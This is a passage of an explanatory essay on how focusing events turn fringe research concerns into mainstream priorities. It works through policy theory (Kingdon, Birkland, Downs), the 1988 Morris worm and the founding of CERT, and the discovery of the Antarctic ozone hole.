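# How sudden events turned fringe research concerns into mainstream priorities

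## What a focusing event is and what it can change

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare event that reveals actual or possible harm and that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time. Oil spills, hijackings and school shootings are the usual examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a government that has ignored a problem for years may take it up within weeks. The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in a 1984 book on policymaking in Washington, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

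Something similar seems to happen in research fields. A small group works on a danger most colleagues consider remote or eccentric, an event makes the news, and some years later the danger has its own conferences, grants and regulations. The Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, has a reputation as such an event in computer security. The 1985 report of the ozone hole has the same reputation in atmospheric science. So does the 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend. For AI safety, the research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, the candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

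Each of these stories is easy to tell with the event as the cause, and nearly as easy to tell with the research as the cause, since somebody was already working on the problem. The question is which of the two gave the concern its legitimacy, meaning its acceptance as worth serious work.

### Problems, solutions and politics

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy and tried to explain how certain issues came onto the agenda, the set of problems an institution is paying serious attention to at a given time. He argued that three "streams" of activity run through a government, largely independent of one another.

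The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them through indicators such as crime or unemployment rates, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists and advocates often develop without a particular crisis in mind. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the politics stream as the partisan make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. Fairly small changes can affect the politics stream. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the example of a newly appointed judge.

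A policy window is a short period in which someone can join a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or groups who do this, by keeping a proposal ready and promoting it when a window opens.

Kingdon rejected the idea that governments notice a problem, commission some options and choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that somebody may need to produce the solution in advance, because attention tends to shift to another problem before anyone has had time to develop options from scratch.

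The USA Patriot Act is a clear example of an event advancing existing proposals. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The national commission on the attacks was created more than a year later and reported in 2004, so the law owed nothing to its inquiry. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the American right had wanted many of the law's provisions for years. On Kingdon's account, then, events and prior work complement each other. An event may produce little besides attention if no usable proposal is ready, and a proposal can wait indefinitely for a window to open.

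### Which events count

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three different things. One was a crisis or disaster, which can "bowl over" whatever else is on the agenda. Another was a symbol that suddenly catches on, as the CAT scanner did when it came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. The last was a policymaker's personal experience. Kingdon thought that symbols mostly reinforce something people already vaguely sense, and that even disasters need something alongside them, such as an existing worry or a second disaster. A second disaster soon after the first can make the two look like a trend rather than bad luck. In his transport interviews, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year.

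Birkland found this usage too broad to test. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, kept only the disasters and set out the features that an event must have:

- It is sudden. DeLeo and colleagues note that claims that nobody could have foreseen an event are consistently influential, partly because they let the responsible officials blame chance.
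- It is relatively rare. If large hurricanes or shootings became frequent, they might stop focusing anyone's attention.
- It does harm, or it reveals that harm could come later. A near miss can therefore qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest". Air crashes draw more attention than road deaths, although flying is safer, because many people die in one place at one moment.
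- Policymakers and the public learn of it almost simultaneously, which leaves insiders little time to keep the matter among themselves.

In the 2019 paper, Birkland adds that the event must be one the main actors in the field could not have planned for their own advantage. A protest march fails this condition because its organisers choose the date.

The Morris worm fits a strict reading of this definition better than the other cases do. The ozone hole became known through a scientific paper, ProPublica's journalists decided when to publish on COMPAS, and ChatGPT was a product launch that left no visible damage. In these three cases, the sudden event was the disclosure or demonstration of something that had been developing for some time. Other theories of policymaking would readily include them. The advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy change through competing alliances, counts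 recessions and shifts in public opinion as external shocks, and punctuated equilibrium theory, which looks at long stable periods broken by abrupt change, can include court rulings. But a looser definition predicts less. DeLeo, Taylor and Birkland applied theirs strictly enough to exclude COVID-19, arguing that it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts. It seems better to keep the narrow definition and treat the ozone hole, COMPAS and ChatGPT as borderline cases, checking in each whether the mechanism works as it does after an oil spill.

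Birkland calls an event with the right features a *potential* focusing event. Those features are visible on the day, but the event's effect on the agenda can only be known afterward, and many disasters have little effect. Birkland measured how much the size of the agenda changed over roughly the two years after an event, which can be done by counting bills, witnesses before Congress or news stories. The 1989 grounding of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska was clearly a focusing event. It ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990.

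Two years is a rule of thumb, and Birkland concedes that some effects fade much faster and others take much longer. For research it is probably too short, since winning a grant and publishing the first results can take the whole two years. Birkland also admits that scholars tend to study fields prone to disaster, and so may be selecting their cases by outcome. The worm, the ozone hole and COMPAS may have been selected the same way, since people remember them because they had consequences.

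### What happens when attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described the course of public interest as an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage the condition exists, and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public does notice.
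2. In the stage of "alarmed discovery" the public becomes aware of the problem, often after dramatic events, and is confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. People then realise what a solution would cost, and that the arrangements behind the problem benefit somebody, perhaps themselves.
4. Interest declines, as people grow discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and by this time some newer issue is usually entering its own period of alarm.
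5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals.

Only some problems go through this cycle. Downs thought the likely ones hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention.

Downs observed that governments create agencies and programmes while public interest is high, and that these almost always persist after it fades. He concluded that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort, on average, than one the public has yet to discover.

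Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this claim because Downs had based it on impressions rather than measurements. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. Where the data allowed a comparison, organisational activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Areas varied, however, and by their figures housing activity peaked in the 1940s and then fell back to about where it had started. Reorganisations can also move offices around without changing what they do. Still, the general finding supports Downs. Peters and Hogwood also offer a reason why activity stays higher after the peak. A new issue must first get over a "hurdle of legitimacy", meaning acceptance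 as a proper concern of government, and once a programme exists, the issue has already done so. Later arguments are about how to run the programme, and its staff and clients have an interest in defending it.

DeLeo and colleagues present lasting institutional change as the point where Birkland differs from Downs, but given what Downs wrote about agencies, the difference looks like one of emphasis. Both accounts imply that to learn what an event achieved, one should look at what people built during the weeks or months of alarm.

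### Who decides what the event meant

In Birkland's early, fairly mechanical model, something bad happens, officials investigate and learn the cause, and the range of sensible responses narrows. Birkland takes back much of this in the 2019 conference paper, arguing that more attention and information do not necessarily make a problem clearer, and that a large event becomes a symbol to which each side can attach the meaning that suits its goals.

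The September 11 hijackers carried small weapons through airport checkpoints and got into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress addressed both screening and cockpit doors, but advocates also used the attacks to press for many other measures, including better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport employees. People in aviation security had been discussing most of these measures for years.

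Sometimes the official lesson hardly follows from the event. After the September 11 attacks, Congress moved FEMA, the federal disaster relief agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security, even though the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, as Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009). After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which it had the power and the votes to enact.

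DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's streams framework as a theory for situations in which there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Birkland expects many competing explanations soon after an event, and fewer as time passes and the unrealistic ideas drop out. Groups that want change have to act quickly, while groups that like things as they are can wait. When an event appears to have vindicated a line of research, it is therefore worth asking who said so at the time and what other lessons people proposed.

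### From governments to research fields

Political scientists built this theory to explain government agendas, and it may not hold for research fields. Congress has one floor and limited time, whereas a research field has no single agenda, only many people who choose their own problems under pressure from funders, journals and hiring committees. Specialists have usually known of the danger beforehand, so the event is sudden mainly for everybody else. That still fits Birkland's definition, which requires the event to surprise elected officials, general reporters and the public, but allows that experts may well have seen it coming. In research, methods and datasets loosely correspond to policy proposals, and funding and prestige to politics. If these parallels hold, an event should move a field a long way only where somebody already had usable work to offer, which can be checked against cases.

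"Mainstream" also covers several outcomes that writers often treat as one. The first is public attention, which shows up in news coverage and opinion polls. The second is government action, such as hearings, laws, treaties and agencies. The third is money and organisations, including grants, institutes and paid posts. The fourth, standing among researchers, is the hardest to measure. Its best signs are probably that people outside the founding group publish on the problem, departments hire for it, and researchers call it important in surveys.

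One of these outcomes can occur without the others. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom lead to much policy. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law may do little more than send extra money to existing programmes, without anybody learning anything. A rich donor can pay for an institute whose subject most of the profession regards as a waste of time. An event might therefore transform a concern's public profile without changing its reputation among scientists, or the reverse.

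For each case three tests help to separate the event's contribution from that of the research.

Judging what an event changed requires knowing which papers, people, proposals and budgets were already in place, and in which direction they were moving. The Patriot Act, for example, drew on a wish list that existed before September 11. When there is a large stock of earlier work, the event may have led people to take up work they would otherwise have ignored, or the work may have been about to succeed anyway.

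The best evidence that an event changed research priorities is a dated decision made soon afterward by people who gave the event as their reason at the time. The decision might be recorded in a founding document or a budget line. Recollections from ten years later are weaker evidence, because by then the event has become a widely cited symbol.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, but we can make a reasonable estimate from the earlier trend, or from a similar field or country that had no such event. Congress was deadlocked for fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill and passed a law the year after, so it is hard to credit the law to a trend. By contrast, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the civilian nuclear option in the United States was practically dead by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island that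 is popularly believed to have finished it off. An event may also bring forward by several years, perhaps five, a change that was coming anyway, and it may decide which group gets to run it.

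## How an incident creates an institution: the Morris worm and CERT

Computer security was a field about twenty years old when the Morris worm spread across the internet in November 1988. It began in the 1960s, when computers started to serve many users at once and the US Defense Department wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machine. A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported in 1970 that existing technology could not keep such a system secure in an open environment. Two years later, in a study for the Air Force, the consultant James Anderson proposed a remedy called the reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt to read or change data. Users cannot bypass or tamper with it, and it is small enough for someone to verify completely.

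Much of the later research followed from these two reports. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford, in *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), an essay from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, names cryptography, formal verification and limiting covert channels as the three main subjects of security research in 1988. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Covert channels are indirect ways for one program to leak information to another, for instance by slowing the machine down in a pattern that the other program can time. All three subjects suited a client that wanted to keep secrets on computers under its own control.

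Some work was more closely related to the worm. Researchers at Xerox had described experiments with benign worm programs in 1982. Fred Cohen, at the University of Southern California, wrote a virus for a security seminar in 1983 and formally defined the term. SRI International, a research institute in California, was building a system to detect intrusions in progress. Its developers believed that an improved prototype would have noticed at least one of the worm's methods of attack, according to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), a file of memos and minutes from the weeks after the worm. But this kind of work had little prestige, and Spafford has recalled being told that applied security had no future.

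### What the worm did

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It could run on only two makes of machine, both using a version of the UNIX operating system from the University of California at Berkeley, but these were common at universities and laboratories. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes four ways in:

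- Sendmail, the program that routed electronic mail, had a debugging option that let a sender supply commands in place of an address. Suppliers and administrators often left the option switched on.
- Fingerd, a program that answered queries about a machine's users, set aside 512 bytes for each query and did not check the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and on one of the two makes the excess caused the machine to run the worm's own instructions.
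- The worm guessed passwords, trying variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's online dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly broke more than half of their passwords.
- Many machines accepted logins from "trusted" neighbours without a password, so the worm could spread quickly inside a local network once it had entered one computer.

The worm exploited kinds of flaws that were already known. Anderson had explained in 1972 how a program that fails to check where its input goes can let a user inject code and take control of the machine. Spafford remarks that experienced programmers knew the routine behind the fingerd flaw was unsafe, and that many kept using it.

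The worm overloaded computers by infecting them repeatedly, though it destroyed no files. Each copy was supposed to look for other copies on the same machine so that one of them would shut down, but one in seven skipped the check. Copies accumulated until the machines had no capacity left for anything else.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, traced this figure to press accounts (GAO, 1989). These reportedly relied on an estimate by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole network, although the proportion of vulnerable computers differed between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections.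 Spafford wrote that the worm infected less than 5 per cent of machines, or fewer than 3,000 on a network of 60,000. Nobody made an official count because no organisation was responsible for it. The usual figure is probably at least double the true number, and estimates of the cost vary even more, from $100,000 to $10 million.

### Five weeks from repair to response team

University programmers stopped the worm, mostly by improvising. The Berkeley group that maintained the affected version of UNIX released a first fix for sendmail before 6 a.m. on 3 November. Groups at Berkeley and MIT reverse-engineered the worm over the next night, and by the evening of Friday 4 November most sites were rid of it.

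The technical work went well, but the results often failed to reach the people who needed them. A friend of Morris's at Harvard posted an anonymous warning, with brief instructions for stopping the worm, at 3.34 on the first morning. The warning took about 26 hours to reach MIT. Programmers at Purdue worked out the fingerd attack that afternoon, but a mail fault kept their explanation from leaving the university. Berkeley and MIT knew that the first sendmail repair was not enough, but nobody told the other sites for more than twelve hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no UNIX expert and received conflicting advice about which repairs to trust. Many sites had also disconnected themselves for safety, which kept them from receiving the repairs. According to Spafford, many administrators learned of the problem from newspapers or television.

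On Tuesday 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency (NSA), brought the participants together for a post-mortem. More than 75 people attended by the organisers' count, though Spafford remembered about 50. They concluded that an "old boy network" of programmers who happened to know one another had stopped the worm, and that government staff had played a small part. The first of their eleven unanimous recommendations was to create a central place where computer managers could report problems and get solutions.

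William Scherlis and Stephen Squires worked at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the network from which the internet grew. They had spent three days taking calls and passing information between sites. In a memo to the agency's director, also dated 8 November, they proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" that would coordinate the response to emergencies, deal with rumours of viruses, and serve as a focal point for prevention. The proposal became CERT. The functions that DARPA later described to GAO were nearly the same as those in the memo, with the addition of handling information about software flaws and their repairs.

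Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) describes how the team came to be based at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. On 14 November, DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, director of the university's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to put the team at the institute. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December. That night a federal laboratory on the West Coast called to report an intruder in its computers.

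Dates in the Department of Defense file indicate that DARPA decided to create the centre before the incident that Spafford says prompted it. In his account, the post-mortem produced no centre, and DARPA acted because a separate break-in to a military network on 29 November came so soon after the worm. But a review team of senior defence officials, including Fields, also met in mid-November, and their report refers to a prototype centre that the Software Engineering Institute was already starting for DARPA. Officials cleared that report by telephone on 18 November, eleven days before the break-in. The second incident may well have hurried the announcement or made it easier to justify.

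### Why it took only weeks

The worm had made the need for a coordination point obvious to everyone involved, and CERT met that need. During the attack, people did not know whom to tell, whose fix to trust or who was responsible for what. The military's network monitoring centre noticed nothing, because the worm's traffic looked like ordinary activity.

CERT was also a small organization to create. GAO describes a centre with five staff and more than a hundred outside specialists who had agreed to be on call. Like the AI safety institutes that governments founded decades later, it could only advise, so Congress did not have to pass a law and no other agency had to give up powers. DARPA could pay for it from existing funds and place it in an institute that the Defense Department already supported. DARPA also had its own reasons to care, since the worm had infected the computers of the office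 where Scherlis and Squires worked.

The proposal for CERT seems to have been written in the six days after the worm, whereas Kingdon's account would lead one to expect a proposal that already existed and was waiting for an opportunity. CERT was less new than this suggests, however, because it gave a telephone number and a small staff to a group of experts who were already cooperating. DARPA also had earlier experience to draw on. In May 1988 a rumour of an imminent virus prompted a great deal of defensive work across the network before it turned out to be a hoax, and Scherlis and Squires wrote that many of their procedures in November came from that experience.

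The worm led to an advisory team, CERT, within five weeks, but it did not lead to a central authority for internet security. GAO's *Computer Security*, published in June 1989, approved of CERT but called it insufficient, because nobody was in charge of security for the internet as a whole. Software suppliers were slow to repair known flaws, and some had still not supplied patches for the worm's two main points of entry more than a month after the worm struck. Many of the people who ran research computers did so part-time and were not very concerned with security. GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up an interagency group to make policy and give direction. GAO's web page for the report lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. The science adviser's office had said that it did not intend to follow the recommendation, and that any action would depend on a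 pending bill about a new research network.

At least one House subcommittee may have taken an interest in network security before the worm. The 1989 GAO report answers a request dated 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm, from Edward Markey, who chaired a subcommittee on telecommunications and finance. The date may be a mistake, because GAO (1990), a companion report for Markey about the computers behind securities trading, answers a request of 14 December 1988. But the 1989 report gives the October date twice, and GAO did most of the work for it between November and March, so a mid-December request would have come after the work began. If the October date is right, the letter cannot have asked about the worm. It is unclear what it did ask for, but the report mentions "subsequent agreements" with Markey's office, so he may have asked about something broader, such as network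 security in general, and turned the inquiry towards the worm after it happened.

Even without the worm, a response team would probably have appeared within a few years. The number of host computers on the internet had grown from about 20,000 in early 1987 to more than 60,000 in early 1989, the May hoax had already exposed the confusion, and intruders broke into several more sites that November and December. But the team might have come later and in another form. The officials who reviewed the incident for the Secretary of Defense wanted a national centre, staffed day and night, under the joint control of the NSA and the civilian standards agency, and they described DARPA's effort as a prototype for it. The worm gave an advantage to the people who could act first, and a chance meeting helped lead them to base the team in Pittsburgh.

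CERT outlasted the alarm over the worm, as Downs said such bodies do. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre in February 1989. The National Academies Press's *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* describes a "flurry" of attempts to anticipate the next attack, including several new teams on call around the clock. By 2015 there were 316 response teams in 69 countries, and CERT's original director still held the post.

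### Academic standing came later

The worm does fairly well on the first three outcomes set out earlier. It was the leading story in the international press for days, it brought a congressional hearing, and it led to a funded organisation with paid posts. All this happened well within Birkland's two years. The claim that the worm also made computer security a respectable field of research is much weaker.

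Spafford is a good witness on this point because he has strong reason to think the worm important. He analysed it as it spread, and his mailing list for people fighting it grew to more than 300 recipients. But in the CERIAS essay he writes that until the late 1990s many people believed security was a matter of careful housekeeping and not a valid field of study. He often met this attitude among academics, and was told it had come up in the discussion of his own tenure. He dates the first degree programme in the subject to 2000, at Purdue, twelve years after the worm spread. This is one person's recollection, written 35 years after the worm, and Purdue may not have been typical, but the date of the degree programme does not depend on anyone's memory of attitudes.

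Testimony from 2001 also suggests that the worm did not turn computer security into a mainstream research field. That October, William Wulf, a computer scientist who was then president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the House Science Committee that only 100 to 200 people were doing serious research on the subject. His figure was an estimate, and it depends heavily on what counts as serious. He was also arguing for more research, which gave him some reason to stress how little there was. There is no matching figure for 1988, so the community may have grown a good deal from a tiny base. Even so, thirteen years after the worm, 200 people was very few for a country whose commerce had moved onto the internet.

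Other events led to the hearing. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected some 359,000 computers in less than fourteen hours. It used the same general kind of flaw as the fingerd attack, input too long for the space set aside for it, and Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. The attacks of 11 September followed, and a week later another fast-moving worm, Nimda, appeared. Although the hijackers had not attacked any computer network, Congress was suddenly looking for weaknesses of every kind, and people who had spent years asking for security research money now had an audience. Spafford was among those who testified that October. The pattern is close to what Birkland found in aviation security.

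This time the response was aimed at researchers. The Cyber Security Research and Development Act, which became law in November 2002, authorised roughly $900 million over five years for the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to fund research grants, university centres, graduate students and new faculty. Congress stated in the Act that the field, fourteen years after the worm, still had too little long-term research funding and too few outstanding researchers.

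The Act took time to have an effect, because it only authorised spending and Congress had to appropriate the money separately. In 2005 a presidential advisory committee still put the number of active specialists in the country's universities at fewer than 250. The attacks of 2001 were also not the only cause of the change in attitude. Spafford says doubts about the field were already fading in the late 1990s, and Purdue started its degree programme before Code Red or the hijackings. The growth of online business and the crime that came with it seems the likelier cause of that earlier shift.

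### Whether the worm changed what researchers studied

Money and status may be the wrong measures of the worm's effect, since a field can change direction before it grows. Perhaps the worm taught researchers that their subject was too narrow. Spafford takes a similar view, arguing that it showed security had to cover more than cryptography, proofs and covert channels. A reference monitor protects the core of an operating system, but the worm came in through a mail program and a directory service that ran outside that core. Within a week, Scherlis and Squires wrote that even a highly trusted operating system would probably not have stopped a virus from spreading through errors in such programs, although it could have protected the data.

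The worm also immediately led programmers to check UNIX for other flaws. They found more in sendmail, and found the fingerd mistake in at least two other standard commands. The *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of the computing profession, devoted an issue to papers about the worm, which brought valuable exposure to computer security, a subject with little academic standing at the time.

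The evidence for a lasting change in the direction of research is weaker. For the long term, Scherlis and Squires recommended faster investment in trusted systems and called formal methods a basic technology for that purpose. This was largely the existing programme, with the worm as a new argument for it. More practical work that later expanded the field, such as intrusion detection and the study of viruses, had begun before November 1988, so the worm may have encouraged it but did not start it. Spafford adds that it took further events, including Code Red and Nimda, to get the wider message across.

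The reply is therefore partly right. The worm gave people who already worked on practical security a shared example, and it probably drew in some others. Their colleagues remained unconvinced that the work deserved posts, students or long-term funding. CERT could do little to change this, because DARPA had designed it to answer calls and pass on fixes, which it could do well without changing academics' opinion of the subject. University departments made their own hiring decisions, and they continued to regard security as routine maintenance for about another decade.

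## How a measurement confirms a predicted danger: the ozone hole

When British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, chemists had been warning of damage to the layer for eleven years. The United States had already banned most of the aerosol sprays they blamed, and 28 countries had signed a treaty on the subject two months earlier. But nobody had predicted such a large loss over Antarctica. The case differs from the Morris worm because ozone researchers were already looking for the danger, although they were looking in the wrong place.

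Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the atmospheric layer that begins roughly ten kilometres up. There it absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which damages DNA and can cause skin cancer.

### The 1974 hypothesis

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are not flammable or poisonous, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans from the 1930s. Annual sales of aerosol cans that used CFCs had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

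In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, were studying the exhaust of NASA's rockets. They worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades, but there seemed to be very little chlorine up there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, identified a large source. Their argument ran as follows:

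1. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and barely dissolve in rain. They survive for something like 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.
2. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that does not reach the ground. The light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
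4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own, so the chlorine atom comes out unchanged: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. It can then attack another ozone molecule.

Because the chlorine survives each round, a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. The cycle pauses when a chlorine atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, although another reaction can free the chlorine. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine drifts back down and rain washes it out.

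Molina and Rowland calculated that if emissions stayed at the rates of the time, CFCs in the air would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their existing level. Waiting for proof was risky because the gases take years to reach the stratosphere, so any ozone loss scientists observed would probably get worse for some time, even if production fell at once. Molina and Rowland also acknowledged that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaves on the surface of particles in the stratosphere.

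### Spray cans and a treaty without limits

The hypothesis met a "firestorm" of criticism from scientists and business, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), US Senate testimony by the former chief American negotiator on ozone. Five companies dominated CFC production: DuPont and Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. *Ozone and climate governance*, by the sociologist Grundmann (2018), dates the industry's resistance to regulation from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. The companies had a fair point about the evidence, because even in the mid-1980s, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health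 by depleting ozone.

In the United States, Rowland argued publicly for a ban on CFC sprays, newspapers took up the subject, and shoppers could easily switch to roll-on deodorants, pump sprays or cans that used butane. In a 2001 address, Benedick said that millions of people did so between 1976 and 1978, and that the market collapsed as a result before any regulation was in force. The federal government adopted its partial ban in 1977. A theoretical paper, energetic advocates and cheap substitutes had therefore led to public attention and government action in the United States within about three years, before anyone had measured any damage.

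International action was slower. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the ozone treaties, lists a World Plan of Action in 1977, a negotiating group in 1981, a first draft convention in 1982 and a first specific proposal to control CFCs in 1983. *How the World Mobilized to Shrink the Hole in the Ozone Layer* (Kuthunur, 2025) recounts that 28 countries, including most CFC-producing countries, signed the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. The convention called for more research and set no binding limits, but it came with a mandate for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiating a protocol to regulate the chemicals, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes.

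Forecasts in the early 1980s did not suggest an emergency. The best models indicated that continued production at current rates would destroy about 2 to 4 per cent of the ozone layer by the end of the twenty-first century, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, a retrospective in *Nature* by Solomon, one of the chemists who later explained the hole. None suggested that the poles would be especially sensitive.

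### The record from Halley

The British measurements came from the Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument from the 1920s. It compares the intensity of sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one wavelength of each pair more strongly than the other, so the ratio of the two intensities gives the total ozone overhead. Scientists report this total in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. Stations around the world had used the same make of instrument for decades. The British Antarctic Survey explains that this lets scientists attribute a change in the readings to the atmosphere rather than to a change in technique.

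The Survey had measured ozone regularly at Halley Bay and the Argentine Islands, both in Antarctica, since 1957. Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, found inconsistencies in the constants used for different instruments and recalculated the figures. That year the Survey hired Jonathan Shanklin, a 24-year-old physicist, who had to check a large backlog of readings on paper. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Shanklin prepared a display for an open day in Cambridge. The public was worried about spray cans and Concorde's exhaust, and he expected to reassure visitors by showing that ozone had not changed in a decade, but the spring values were lower. He at first thought this was a local peculiarity, "only of scientific interest".

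Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the results in *Nature* on 16 May 1985, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. According to the British Antarctic Survey, the October average at Halley from 1957 to 1972 was 300 Dobson units, or three millimetres of ozone. In October 1983 it fell below 200 for the first time, and by 1984 the October layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The decline had begun in the late 1970s and appeared only in the southern spring.

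The group had also checked whether the winds could be responsible, but the circulation of the lower stratosphere appeared unchanged. They therefore looked for a chemical cause, and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere "uniquely sensitive" to chlorine. The sensitivity was real, although they proposed the wrong reactions to explain it. They also criticised the habit of treating one-dimensional atmospheric models, calculated for 30 degrees north, as estimates for the whole world.

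This paper supported the 1974 hypothesis but did not fully confirm it. Molina and Rowland's work implied a slow, worldwide loss of ozone, which later modellers expected to appear first about 40 kilometres up. The British team had found a sudden, seasonal loss over Antarctica, and had only circumstantial evidence that CFCs caused it.

### Why the models had missed it

The models left out the thin clouds that form in the Antarctic winter, when the temperature of the ozone layer drops below about −78°C. Most of the chlorine from CFCs ends up in compounds that don't destroy ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. These compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles, turning the chlorine into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, it releases a large amount of active chlorine at once.

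At these heights there are few free oxygen atoms, so the last step of the 1974 cycle would run too slowly to account for the loss. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight breaks up the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms to attack more ozone. Molina and Rowland had said that their calculation left out reactions on particles, and eleven years later the models still omitted them. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, a 1986 paper by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, including Rowland, helped fill the gap by proposing the cloud chemistry.

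Other explanations were still credible in 1985 and 1986. One was that ozone-poor air was rising from the lower atmosphere and pushing the ozone aside. A chapter of the 1988 scientific review published by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, describes another, in which solar activity produced nitrogen oxides at great heights, which then sank over Antarctica and destroyed the ozone. If chlorine was responsible instead, the air losing ozone should contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, whereas rising air could lower the ozone without any chlorine monoxide.

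In 1986, Solomon and other scientists went to the American station at McMurdo to find out. They measured chlorine monoxide and chlorine dioxide at roughly a hundred times their abundance elsewhere. In 1987, researchers flew instruments south from Chile into the hole and recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide where ozone fell. The ground and air measurements both pointed to chlorine.

### What NASA's satellite had recorded

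The popular story that NASA's satellites saw the hole first and the software discarded the evidence is mostly wrong. Benedick told it to the Senate, saying that computers had been programmed to reject readings too far below what the models allowed. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), by two NASA scientists who had worked on the data, explains what happened.

The Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using standard profiles that ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It flagged results well below that range as unreliable, but kept them. Slow computers put the processing about nine months behind, so the team did not reach the October 1983 data until June 1984. They noticed within hours that the software had flagged a large number of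 results over Antarctica.

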